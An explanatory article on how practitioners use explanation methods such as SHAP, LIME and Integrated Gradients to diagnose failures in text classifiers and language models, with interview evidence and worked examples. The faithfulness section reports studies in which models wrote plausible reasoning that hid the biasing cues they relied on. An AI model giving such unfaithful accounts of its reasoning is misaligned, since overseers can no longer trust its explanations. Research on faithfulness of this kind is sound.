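# How practitioners use explanation methods to diagnose text models

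## What does it mean to diagnose a text model?

Explanation methods are techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Practitioners (the engineers and data scientists who build, adapt, test or maintain text systems) use them when a system fails, such as when a filter labels an ordinary message as spam or a chatbot states a refund policy that doesn't exist. The program usually runs without an error message in these cases, so searching for a faulty line of code finds nothing. The fault may be in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts using example texts, or in the data and software around the model.

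The difficulty is fairly new. Language software long relied on rules, decision trees and simple statistical models that a person could inspect directly (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*). A logistic regression that sorts film reviews gives each word one weight, and a large positive weight on "excellent" shows that the word counts towards a favourable verdict. Even these weights can mislead. When several words tend to occur together, the model divides the weight among them, so a less important word that occurs alone can end up with a larger weight (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability in Practice*). Neural networks now do most of this work, and they combine millions or billions of weights in non-linear ways, so nobody can explain a decision by reading the weights directly.

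### Labels and generated text

A classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list, so there is one decision to explain. It computes a probability for each label, say 0.92 for "spam" and 0.08 for "not spam", and the system normally picks the label with the highest one.

A language model that generates text makes a long series of decisions. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. From all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The token probability is therefore always conditional on the input *x* and on everything the model has already written, and the probability of a whole output of *T* tokens is the product

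P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

After the words "The inquiry blamed the", a model might assign a probability of 0.55 to "chair", 0.20 to "board" and 0.04 to "auditor". These probabilities measure how expected each continuation is, not whether it is true. A low probability for a long passage doesn't indicate an error either, because even a twenty-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of only about 0.12.

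The two kinds of model are often built differently too. Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate this with attention, the mechanism by which these networks pass information between tokens. A token in BERT, a model often used in classifiers, can draw on words to both sides of it, while a token in GPT-2, a text generator, can draw only on earlier ones. But the difference in task matters most for diagnosis, since a practitioner can also prompt a text generator to reply with a single label.

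Suppose a language model summarises reports of company inquiries. One twelve-paragraph report mentions the chair in the opening and names Maria Lindt, the auditor who signed the false accounts, in paragraph eleven. The model's three-sentence summary is fluent and accurate but omits Lindt. Generating it took perhaps seventy token choices, and no single one of them was the choice to leave her out.

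### Measuring, explaining and diagnosing

To measure the failure, a practitioner might collect 200 reports in which an important person appears only in the final third, and count the summaries that omit that person. If 130 do, the team knows how large the problem is but not what to change. Saban (2026) similarly complains in *FailureScope* that standard benchmarks, the shared test sets on which researchers compare models, give an overall accuracy when practitioners need to know which capability a model lacks. More detailed tests help only partly. In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Beekman (2026) observes that suites of behavioural tests mainly locate failures and offer little help with their causes.

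A count of failures can even suggest the wrong cause. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott examined 5,400 classifications of election misinformation and the cases in which a language model's answer came back as "Inconclusive". Prompts with worked examples produced 38 times as many of these failures as prompts without them, but 70.8 per cent of the failures were due to simple problems with parsing, the step that reads a label out of the model's reply. A team that relied on the count alone might have concluded that the examples confused the model and spent its time rewriting them.

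Explaining one output means accounting for a single result, such as the summary without Lindt. Most research has been at this level. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed, 46 explain individual predictions and four explain a model's behaviour as a whole, although the survey's focus on work that justifies predictions skews the count. For the Lindt summary, a practitioner could score each input token and get a heat map for that document alone, with dark opening paragraphs and a pale paragraph eleven.

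Diagnosis looks for a plausible, testable reason for a recurring failure. Beekman describes it as an iterative process driven by hypotheses, and its typical question as a contrastive one: why did the model produce an incorrect output here rather than a correct one? For the summariser there are at least four possible answers, and each can be tested because each predicts something different. The application may trim long reports before the model receives them, which a practitioner can check by reading the log of what the application sent. The model may favour openings, which they can test by moving paragraph eleven to the top without changing anything else. The three-sentence limit may leave no room for late material, which they can test by asking for six sentences. Or the model may treat auditors as minor figures, which they can test by changing "auditor" to "chief executive". Trimming would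 be a fault of the surrounding software, and Beekman mentions others of that kind, such as a failure in the retrieval step, which fetches documents for the model.

Beekman works through a similar case. A summariser omits entities named in the source, and attribution scores concentrate on the opening sentences. The practitioner hypothesises that the model relies on position, then checks whether the pattern recurs. The attribution scores are weaker evidence than they look, because many reports put the important content first. A model that correctly identified important content would therefore produce much the same pattern across many documents. Moving the opening paragraph to a different position distinguishes the two explanations.

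Diagnosing a recurring failure also means finding where it stops. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automates this by grouping similar failures and pairing those at the edge of each group with the nearest inputs that the model handled correctly. A second language model then describes the failure from this evidence. For the summariser, one pair might be two nearly identical reports whose summaries keep the name when it appears in paragraph six but omit it when it appears in paragraph eight. *EvalRx* (2026), an automated system for diagnosing and repairing models, also uses individual successes and failures rather than relying only on aggregate accuracy.

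A diagnosis of a classifier can be quite short. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) examines detectors of machine-written text that score very well on the dataset they were trained on and poorly on others. It uses SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. In the detector for one dataset, the variety of parts of speech contributed most; in the detector for another, the number of paragraphs and how much the text compresses did. The paper concludes that the detectors had learned patterns specific to their datasets rather than a general mark of machine authorship. That reading fits the evidence, and retraining a detector without the paragraph count would test it directly. The diagnosis was easier because these detectors had a fixed list of named features and a single label to explain, both of which the summariser lacks.

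### Faithfulness, plausibility, usefulness and expressiveness

Suppose the practitioner asks the summariser why it left Lindt out, and the reply is that she was peripheral to the events. If moving paragraph eleven to the top makes her name appear in the summary, the stated reason cannot fully explain the omission, because her part in the events has not changed. The explanation has plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks reasonable to a person, but lacks faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output.

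In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers should define faithfulness explicitly and evaluate it separately from plausibility, because much work had not distinguished the two. They also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Since critics can find a counterexample to almost any method, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking to what degree, and how often, a method's explanations are faithful in practice. Camburu, whose definition is quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), makes the related point that an explanation can argue soundly for the right answer without describing how the model reached it.

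Experiments have produced cases much like Lindt's. Mohammadi and colleagues recount a study by Turpin and colleagues, who planted biasing cues in prompts and found that models often wrote plausible step-by-step reasoning that never mentioned the cue. Later work found that models trained to reason at length acknowledged hints they demonstrably relied on in under 20 per cent of the cases probed. There is some dispute about what such omissions prove. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, cites the counterargument that a model may leave out a cue because its token budget is limited, which would make its written reasoning incomplete but not false. The distinction matters little to a practitioner looking for a fault, who needs to find the missing cue in either case.

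Plausibility is also easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can ask people for ratings. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, as Sun notes, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy, and the proxies can disagree. Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that evaluations of models' explanations have leaned towards plausibility for similar reasons. They also conjecture that training on human feedback, which rewards replies that people like, may work against faithful explanations.

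Usefulness is the degree to which an explanation helps someone reach a goal, and it can vary independently of the other two properties. A printout of every multiplication inside the summariser would be perfectly faithful but help no one. In another Delft master's thesis, *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, Nelen (2024) therefore asks that an explanation be relatively faithful, understandable to its recipient and useful for that person's ends. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and universities between December 2023 and September 2024 and heard similar criteria. The interviewees wanted simple explanations that reflect what the model does and ease debugging, for instance by pointing to the data samples behind wrong decisions.

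A stricter test of an explanation's usefulness for diagnosis is whether it gives the practitioner anything beyond an educated guess. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied this test to four published debugging cases in which an interpretability tool had supplied the hypothesis. The researchers described only the misbehaviour to Anthropic's model Opus and asked for its top five hypotheses. In each case, Opus could guess the cause that the tool had found. Four cases are few, and the researchers grant that generating hypotheses is valuable in other work, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts. Still, anyone who has read a few bad summaries will guess "it favours the opening" without a heat map. An explanation method is useful on the summariser if it helps the practitioner distinguish that guess from other possible causes.

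Expressiveness is the range of facts about a failure that a form of explanation can convey. Scores on single tokens can show that the opening counted heavily, but not that two passages mattered only in combination, or that the summaries in the training data rarely went beyond the third paragraph. Sun gives the example of fact-checking a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Scores on single tokens highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Scores on pairs of tokens can link "USA" to "California", and scores on pairs of phrases can link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". The verdict depends on that second link. All three kinds of score could be equally faithful despite differing in expressiveness.

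### Families of explanation and the access they need

The literature uses "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently for these methods. Seven of the 15 people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed considered the terms interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, and ten tied interpretability to its inner workings. Beekman's thesis makes roughly the same distinction. Nelen's thesis, which had the same daily supervisor, instead defines explainability as the degree to which a system can explain the cause of its decisions, and interpretability as whether the user can make sense of the model's behaviour, through either its internals or explanations. Below, "explanation method" covers every technique that accounts for a model's output, "internal analysis" covers those that study the model's components, and "interpretability" appears only where a source uses the word.

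The methods a practitioner can use depend on their access to the model. With text-only access, they can send an input and read the reply. With token probabilities, they can also see the probability the model assigned to each token, and sometimes the leading alternatives. With the full weights, they can inspect every intermediate computation.

| Family | What it provides | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
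| Attribution | It gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to an output. | Text only for crude versions that delete passages and compare replies; token probabilities for finer scores; weights for methods that use gradients |
| Contrastive | It accounts for one output as against a named alternative, such as "chair" as against "auditor". | Usually token probabilities; weights for gradient versions |
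| Counterfactual | It finds a minimal edit to the input that changes the output. | Text only |
| Training-example | It points to items in the training data that resemble the case or influenced the output. | The training data, and weights to estimate influence |
| Uncertainty | It estimates how unsure the model was of an output. | Token probabilities; text only if the practitioner samples several replies and compares them |
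| Self-explanation | It is text in which the model states reasons for its own output. | Text only |
| Internal analysis | It relates an output to components or representations inside the model. | Weights |

Many authors recognise only two levels, "black-box" for inputs and outputs and "white-box" for internals, and they do not all draw the boundary in the same place. *EvalRx* counts logits, the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities, as white-box signals. A middle level is useful because some hosted services return token probabilities but keep the weights private. The same method can also belong to different levels in different software. Mohammadi and colleagues class SHAP as model-agnostic, meaning that it needs only inputs and outputs, while Beekman's toolkit lists it as requiring access to the model's internals.

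Nelen restricted the Delft tool to models with open weights because they permit more methods. A practitioner with a closed model can still edit the input, which is enough to move paragraph eleven, and can also use edits to check the model's explanations of its own answers. Sun describes a check in which the tester inserts a word that changes the model's answer, then looks for that word in the model's stated reasons. If the word is missing, the explanation has failed the test. Researchers have adapted this test to closed models that return no probabilities. Critics reply that it measures only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, not whether the same computation produced both.

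## Which explanation methods do practitioners say they use, and why?

Practitioners who work with text mostly report using attribution methods, especially SHAP and LIME. Both vary the words of an input and use the changes in the model's prediction to estimate how much each word contributed. The most detailed evidence comes from interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, who recorded what people say they have used. This may differ from what helps them find faults.

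The researchers wrote to 94 experts and interviewed 15, of whom 14 had expressed interest and one came through a referral. Only people with experience in both language processing and explainability qualified, so the study can show which methods such people choose but not how many text practitioners use explanation methods. The participants worked in nine countries and had two to ten years of experience. Most were data scientists, machine-learning engineers or university researchers.

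The paper's table of participants lists ten people in industry and five at universities, but its discussion of limitations counts nine practitioners and six people from research institutions. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though counting the one participant from a start-up's research and development lab as a researcher would account for it. Most of the paper's counts combine all 15 people, so at least a third of this evidence on practitioners comes from university researchers.

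### What the interviewees used

Eight interviewees named SHAP-based methods and seven named LIME. Six named gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients, which use the model's internals to calculate how sensitive a prediction is to each word. Three mentioned attention-based scores, explainable word embeddings, or decision trees, which a person can read directly. They used these in addition to SHAP or LIME, mostly to get a different type of explanation or to compare results.

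Most of the interviewees had used SHAP or LIME, but the paper's figure of 100 per cent is doubtful. Its summary table lists all 15 interviewees as users of perturbation methods, the category in which it puts SHAP and LIME, but the table may simply add the eight mentions of SHAP to the seven of LIME. That sum would count twice anyone who used both, and the text says that interviewees used "either or both". If five people had used both, for example, the 15 mentions would come from ten people. The paper also says that every industry interviewee used these methods, which would put the true number of users at nine or more.

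Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The paper doesn't break the answers down by method, so readers can't tell whether SHAP users were more satisfied than users of gradient methods. It also doesn't break them down by goal, though the goals varied a good deal.

### Justifying a model and debugging it

The paper's table of motives places 13 of the 15 interviewees at least partly under "explain to justify", a category that includes winning users' trust and complying with regulations. For example, a data scientist at an AI consultancy described explanations as a way to reassure clients who would otherwise block a project. Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven interviewees, including some in finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs. Five treated it as an additional feature, and three had not considered it as either.

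Debugging was a less common aim, listed in the table as a motive for four people. The text also mentions two who wanted to debug machine translation and one who worked on legal applications, so at most seven people had this aim. Most of the sample may never have used an explanation method for diagnosis.

What people need from an explanation depends on how they will use it. Someone who must tell a customer why a model rejected an insurance claim needs an explanation that is both faithful and simple, the two qualities the interviewees wanted most. Someone looking for a fault might accept a complicated explanation as long as it is faithful.

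The survey in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) supports that distinction. It asked 35 experts on explainable AI, 32 of them researchers, to imagine a system that supports decisions, such as one for loan applications or medical diagnosis. The experts rated, from one to five, how important 12 qualities of an explanation would be for several purposes. Their ratings varied significantly with the purpose but not with the type of application. Only the 33 experts with experience developing models rated the qualities for "improving the model", the purpose closest to diagnosis.

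| Quality of the explanation | Improving the model | Assessing what the system can do | Supporting a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is faithful to the model | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| It stays consistent across similar cases | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| It conveys how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| It is open about its own limits | 4.06 | 4.40 | 4.11 | 4.43 |
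| It is easy to understand | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.49 |
| It covers everything the model uses | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 4.37 |

Faithfulness scored well above ease of understanding for improving a model. One participant reasoned that people improving a model have the skills to work through a difficult explanation. Ease of understanding scored slightly higher for assessing what a system can do, though the gap of 0.11 is too small to mean much. Consistency across similar cases came second for model improvement, but the interviewees in the text study did not single it out. Consistency matters for diagnosis because practitioners looking for a recurring failure have to compare explanations across many inputs. If the explanations change for no good reason, the pattern may be an artefact of the method.

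These are opinions about imagined situations, mostly from researchers, and none of the five applications generates text. Still, they suggest that the interviewees want simple explanations partly because of their clients and users. Practitioners choosing a method for debugging would do better to prioritize faithfulness.

### Obstacles to adoption

Dhaini and colleagues list ten obstacles, drawing mainly on the industry interviews, but don't count how many people raised each one. One obstacle is that explanation methods can take a great deal of memory and computing time. When resources are short, explanations may arrive too late for a system that must respond immediately. According to the paper, the problem is worse with large language models, for which the interviewees' usual methods become infeasible.

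Software is another difficulty. Some interviewees said that nobody maintains the libraries for certain methods any more, so getting them to run takes extra work. They asked for well-maintained libraries, faster methods, and support for text generation in existing frameworks, which cover a fixed set of classification tasks. Another suggestion was an open platform for explainability modelled on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

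Even when a method runs, its user may be unable to tell whether the explanation is good. Interviewees complained that there are no agreed measures of quality, and they had no benchmarks for comparing explanations from different methods. Explanations could be checked against datasets in which people have marked the reasons for each answer, but such datasets are rare and expensive to make. A match with human reasons would also show that an explanation is plausible rather than that it is faithful to the model.

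Two further obstacles are more specific to language. Interviewees found it harder to get good explanations for models that work on languages other than English, which have fewer large, high-quality datasets. Engineers also may not know the subject of the text, as in the paper's example of an engineer trying to interpret explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts. If the method highlights the name of a drug, the engineer can't judge whether the model was right to rely on it without asking someone who knows the drug.

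### Practitioners in other studies

SHAP also leads in a broader interview study, but LIME does not. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Most did not work mainly with text, and their fields included autonomous driving, face recognition and demand forecasting. According to the abstract, practitioners frequently use SHAP and LIME, but the detailed results connect SHAP with five of the 14 people and LIME with only one. The paper's table of practices lists eight people as having no standard practice, although two of them mention SHAP elsewhere. Samples this small can easily differ by chance, and the evidence that LIME is popular among text practitioners comes largely from seven people.

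Participants in the two studies wanted explanations for similar reasons. Those in the German-based study cited legal requirements and clients who wanted to understand a decision, and three described explanations as a debugging tool. Their choice of method depended on the audience. Data scientists might use SHAP or LIME for technical and legal readers but had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 found it hard to communicate with people outside the technical team. Seven complained that there was no standard approach, and one of them said his team often had to build its own tools for lack of ready-made ones.

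*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) is closer in subject, since it studied 18 practitioners at a large technology company who all worked with text data. It appeared two years before the study by Dhaini and colleagues, which they describe as the first to focus on practitioners' views of explanation methods for text. Its sample was also slightly larger, though it came from one company. The participants worked on varied tasks but had nearly identical difficulties. They struggled to formulate the problem, had to investigate it with other people, and lacked standard practices across teams.

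The researchers then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners. They concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from being taught about the methods regularly as they worked. This may help explain why a few methods dominate. Someone who knows two methods reasonably well and has only heard of the others will probably keep using those two, however good the others are.

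### Why SHAP and LIME lead

SHAP and LIME could be popular because they work better than the alternatives, because they are well known, because the software is easy to obtain, or because they suit the classifiers on which most people have used them. The best direct evidence on how people choose methods is a survey in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). It asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method.

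Attribution was again the most common family, with 24 users, who named 16 different techniques. Respondents said that convenience and popularity influenced their choice of method more often than scientific support did. Of the 34, 18 cited easy implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and ten cited rigorous research backing. They could select several reasons, and their answers cover every method they used on any kind of data, not just SHAP and LIME on text. Eight said they hadn't known which method to choose, and people in that position are likely to choose a popular one.

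For the same paper, a language model classified 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 18 per cent dealt with attribution, compared with 31 per cent on concept-based explanations and 19 per cent on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Practitioners' reliance on attribution therefore doesn't simply mirror current research. One plausible reason is that attribution methods are older and have had time to acquire packages, tutorials and a reputation. The comparison is loose, since the survey of practitioners includes researchers, and a conference paper on a method doesn't show that anyone uses it.

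There is also some evidence that practitioners use SHAP and LIME because these methods suit classification. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that this fit influenced their results, because most of the cases their interviewees described were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, signs of depression and misinformation. SHAP and LIME need a single score that rises or falls as the words change, and a classifier provides one. This explanation is hard to separate from the availability of software, because existing frameworks also mostly support classification. Two interviewees debugged machine translation, where the fit is poor, but the paper doesn't report how well their methods worked.

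The evidence that practitioners use these methods for their merits is weaker, though people do find them helpful. One interviewee said the methods had made it clearer why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims. In the 2026 survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. This is compatible with 11 of 15 text specialists finding their methods insufficient, because the questions differ and a method can help somewhat but still fall short of what its user wanted.

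Users' reports that explanations help also depend on whether they can recognise a bad one. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 people said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The paper also cites earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. In the studies covered here, convenience and familiarity are the best-supported reasons why SHAP and LIME lead. Their fit to classification probably contributes, but the studies don't show that they lead because they are the most accurate.

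### Developers of language-model applications

These findings may already be out of date. Dhaini and colleagues published their study in October 2025, a year after the last interview. They expect practitioners who work with large language models to rely less on SHAP and LIME and to adopt methods designed for such models, but they left that question to future research.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, give a picture of the newer work. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on large language models, in organisations that ranged from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Only one of the 19 worked mainly on classification. The others worked on systems that answer questions, hold conversations or summarise documents, for instance, and a few worked on evaluation or governance.

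The researchers identified ten evaluation activities, none of which is an attribution method. Seventeen practitioners collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Thirteen ran automated tests, but none of these was yet as reliable as the practitioners wanted. Twelve relied on what they called "vibe checks", informal trials in which a developer tries some prompts and judges the replies by feel. One of them, who was building a writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different fictional characters and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet, but she still based the scores on whether a line sounded right to her.

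Some practitioners may have used SHAP or LIME even though neither is on this list. The interviewers asked how people evaluate their products, and a developer who also used an explanation method might not have thought to mention it. The study does show that these practitioners needed a way to diagnose faults. They could often tell that the output was poor but not whether the fault came from the prompt, the document retrieval or the model itself, so they did not know what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. Simple user ratings made it worse. A practitioner in legal research said that a thumbs-down was of little use to him because an answer can go wrong in several specific ways.

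Attribution would address only part of this gap. If the application had trimmed the Lindt report, scores for the remaining tokens could not show that text was missing. A trace could, because it logs each step the application took. Developers of such applications therefore have good reason to read traces before they try an explanation method. Neither interview study counted how many do; one covered explanation methods and the other covered evaluation.

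Model access also limits which explanation methods practitioners can use. Most of the 19 used models through an API, a connection to a model that another company runs. This often rules out gradient methods because they need the model's weights. SHAP and LIME can work from outputs alone, but in a classifier they track a single score, and a free-text reply doesn't come with one.

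## How do the common attribution methods work, and what do they cost?

An attribution method takes a single score f(x) that a model computes from an input *x* and gives each part of the input a share of the credit or blame for that score. For a sentiment classifier, f(x) could be the probability of the label "positive". The methods differ mainly in what they compare the input with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the whole family of methods and argue that all of them make assumptions. Each depends on choices such as what replaces a removed word, and those choices can change the result even when the model stays the same.

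A hypothetical classifier gives the review "not bad" a positive score of 0.7. The score is 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone, and 0.5 with neither word. These four scores fully describe the model's behaviour on this review, but the methods below give different summaries of them, including on whether "bad" raises or lowers the score.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method removes a word, runs the model again and records the drop in the score:

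dᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i).

Removing "not" takes the score from 0.7 to 0.1, so "not" gets 0.6. Removing "bad" takes it to 0.4, so "bad" gets 0.3. Both attributions are positive because removing either word makes the review look less favourable. The result is correct, but a reader who takes 0.3 as a measure of how positive the word "bad" is will misread it.

Deletion scores need not add up to the difference between the full review's score and the empty review's score. Here they sum to 0.9, while the difference is only 0.2. The method can also miss important words that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "excellent" and "superb", deleting either word may barely change the score because the other remains, and both would then look unimportant.

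A text of *n* words requires *n* + 1 model runs, and the practitioner needs only the output scores. They must also decide how to remove a word. Sun lists three options: deleting it, masking it or replacing it with something else. Deletion moves the remaining words closer together and may leave the text ungrammatical. Masking puts a special placeholder where the word was, which suits models like BERT that were trained with such placeholders, but many text generators have none. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the same difficulty with images, where altering pixels may lower the score simply because the network was not trained on anything like the altered image.

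### LIME

LIME removes many combinations of words and looks for a simple formula that predicts the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The software first draws a random number of words to keep, picks that many at random and blanks out the rest. It repeats this thousands of times and runs the model on every masked text. Each masked text then gets a weight according to its closeness to the original,

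π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the two texts and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, the software fits a linear model

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

in which zᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises the weighted squared differences between g and the real model's scores. The coefficients wᵢ are the explanation. To keep it readable, LIME selects at most K words before it calculates the final coefficients.

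"Not bad" has only four possible masked versions, so no sampling is needed. Suppose each missing word halves a text's weight. The full review then has a weight of 1, the single words 0.5 each and the empty text 0.25. The best-fitting line gives "not" 0.37 and "bad" 0.07. If all four texts have equal weight instead, the coefficients become 0.25 and −0.05, so the choice of σ can change whether a word appears to help or to hurt. If the empty text has no weight, the line passes exactly through the other three points and gives the deletion scores, 0.6 and 0.3.

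The line may also fit badly. With the halved weights, it predicts 0.19 for the empty text, where the model's score is 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too non-linear, even close to the input, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggest estimating how well the line fits the masked samples and showing the result to the user. A practitioner who sees a poor fit should distrust the coefficients, even if the highlighted words look sensible.

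LIME's text version records only whether a word is present, so it removes every occurrence of a repeated word at once. Its results also depend on the random seed, the number that determines which masked texts the software draws. Ribeiro and colleagues say the weighting makes the method fairly robust to this sampling noise. Practitioners can easily check this on a particular model by rerunning an explanation with a few different seeds.

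In one example of using LIME for diagnosis, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism had 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME showed that the prediction rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This suggested a fault in the dataset that the accuracy figure had hidden, and a word count confirmed it. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

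### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP takes its way of sharing credit from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The words are the players, and v(S) is the model's score when only the words in a set S are present. The Shapley value of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words and |S| is the number of words in it. The second bracket is the change that word *i* makes when it joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the words in S come before *i* when all the words arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a word makes on arrival.

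Two words can be added in only two orders. If "not" comes first, it moves the score from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. If it comes second, it moves the score from 0.1 to 0.7, a change of +0.6. The average change for "not" is 0.25. "Bad" changes the score by −0.4 when it comes first and by +0.3 when it comes second, which averages −0.05. The two averages sum to 0.2, which is the difference between the scores for the full review and the empty one.

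Deletion gave "bad" +0.3 because it considers only the second of those orders, in which "not" is already there. That is the right comparison for someone who wants to know what would happen if the writer had left the word out. The Shapley value also counts the effect of "bad" without "not", in order to divide the score fairly between the words. Its result of −0.05 is the average of two much larger effects that nearly cancel. A practitioner who wants to know whether the classifier handles negation would learn more from the four original scores, which give the pair a joint effect of 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7. This is more than either word receives under any of these methods. Extensions such as the Shapley-Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, give scores to groups of words to capture such joint effects.

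Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's score for every subset of the words, which takes 2ⁿ runs for a text of n words. A twenty-word text takes 1,048,576 runs, and Sarpong and Commey consider the exact calculation generally infeasible for longer texts. One approximation averages each word's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which the words can be added. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so halving the typical error requires four times as many orders.

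Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, offer another approximation, Kernel SHAP. It fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME but gives the masked texts different weights:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |z|) × |z| × (n − |z|) ],

where |z| is the number of words present and C(n, |z|) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite for the empty text and for the full text, which forces the line to match the model exactly at both. For "not bad", this fixes w₀ at 0.5 and makes the two coefficients sum to 0.2. The best fit under those conditions is 0.25 and −0.05, the Shapley values. In a fifteen-word text, a version with one word left has the same weight as a version with one word missing, and about 1,700 times the weight of a version with seven words left. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as words disappear. Lundberg and Lee had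 compared the two schemes in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and found that they assign non-linear effects to features quite differently.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a proof that, among methods that use such a linear formula, only Shapley values have three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual weights violate the first or third property. The proof assumes that v(S) has already been chosen, so it doesn't determine what the model should receive in place of the missing words.

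For text, this leaves open how to score a passage with a word removed. To score "bad" without "not", the software could insert a fixed placeholder, or it could average over words that people write before "bad", such as "very" or "so". Sarpong and Commey show that averaging over reference values and averaging over what is likely given the remaining words agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence rarely are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the average given the remaining words but approximate it by assuming independence. Two packages that both report "SHAP values" may therefore return different numbers for the same review.

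Variants of SHAP may need different access to the model. Kernel SHAP needs only output scores, whereas Deep SHAP needs access to the network's layers because it passes contributions backwards through them. This probably explains why authors disagree about whether SHAP needs a model's internals.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Gradient methods don't remove anything. They calculate how quickly the score would change if the input changed by a tiny amount, using the same backward pass through the network that training uses. A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the calculation gives a rate of change for each of those numbers. The method called gradient times input multiplies each number by its rate of change and adds up the products for each token. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer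 Language Models*, write it as

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

It needs the model's weights, one forward pass and one backward pass, whatever the length of the text.

The products add up to the output, apart from a constant, for a linear model but not for most others. For example, f = x₁ × x₂ equals 2 at the point (1, 2). Its rate of change there is 2 with respect to x₁ (the value of x₂) and 1 with respect to x₂ (the value of x₁). Multiplying by the inputs gives scores of 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 2 = 2. These sum to 4, twice the value of f, because the method gives each input full credit for an output that depends on both.

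Gradients can also miss an influence altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. Something similar can happen when a classifier's confidence is so high that small changes to the input no longer affect the score.

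Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with both problems by measuring the gradient along a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, which represents the absence of any input, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

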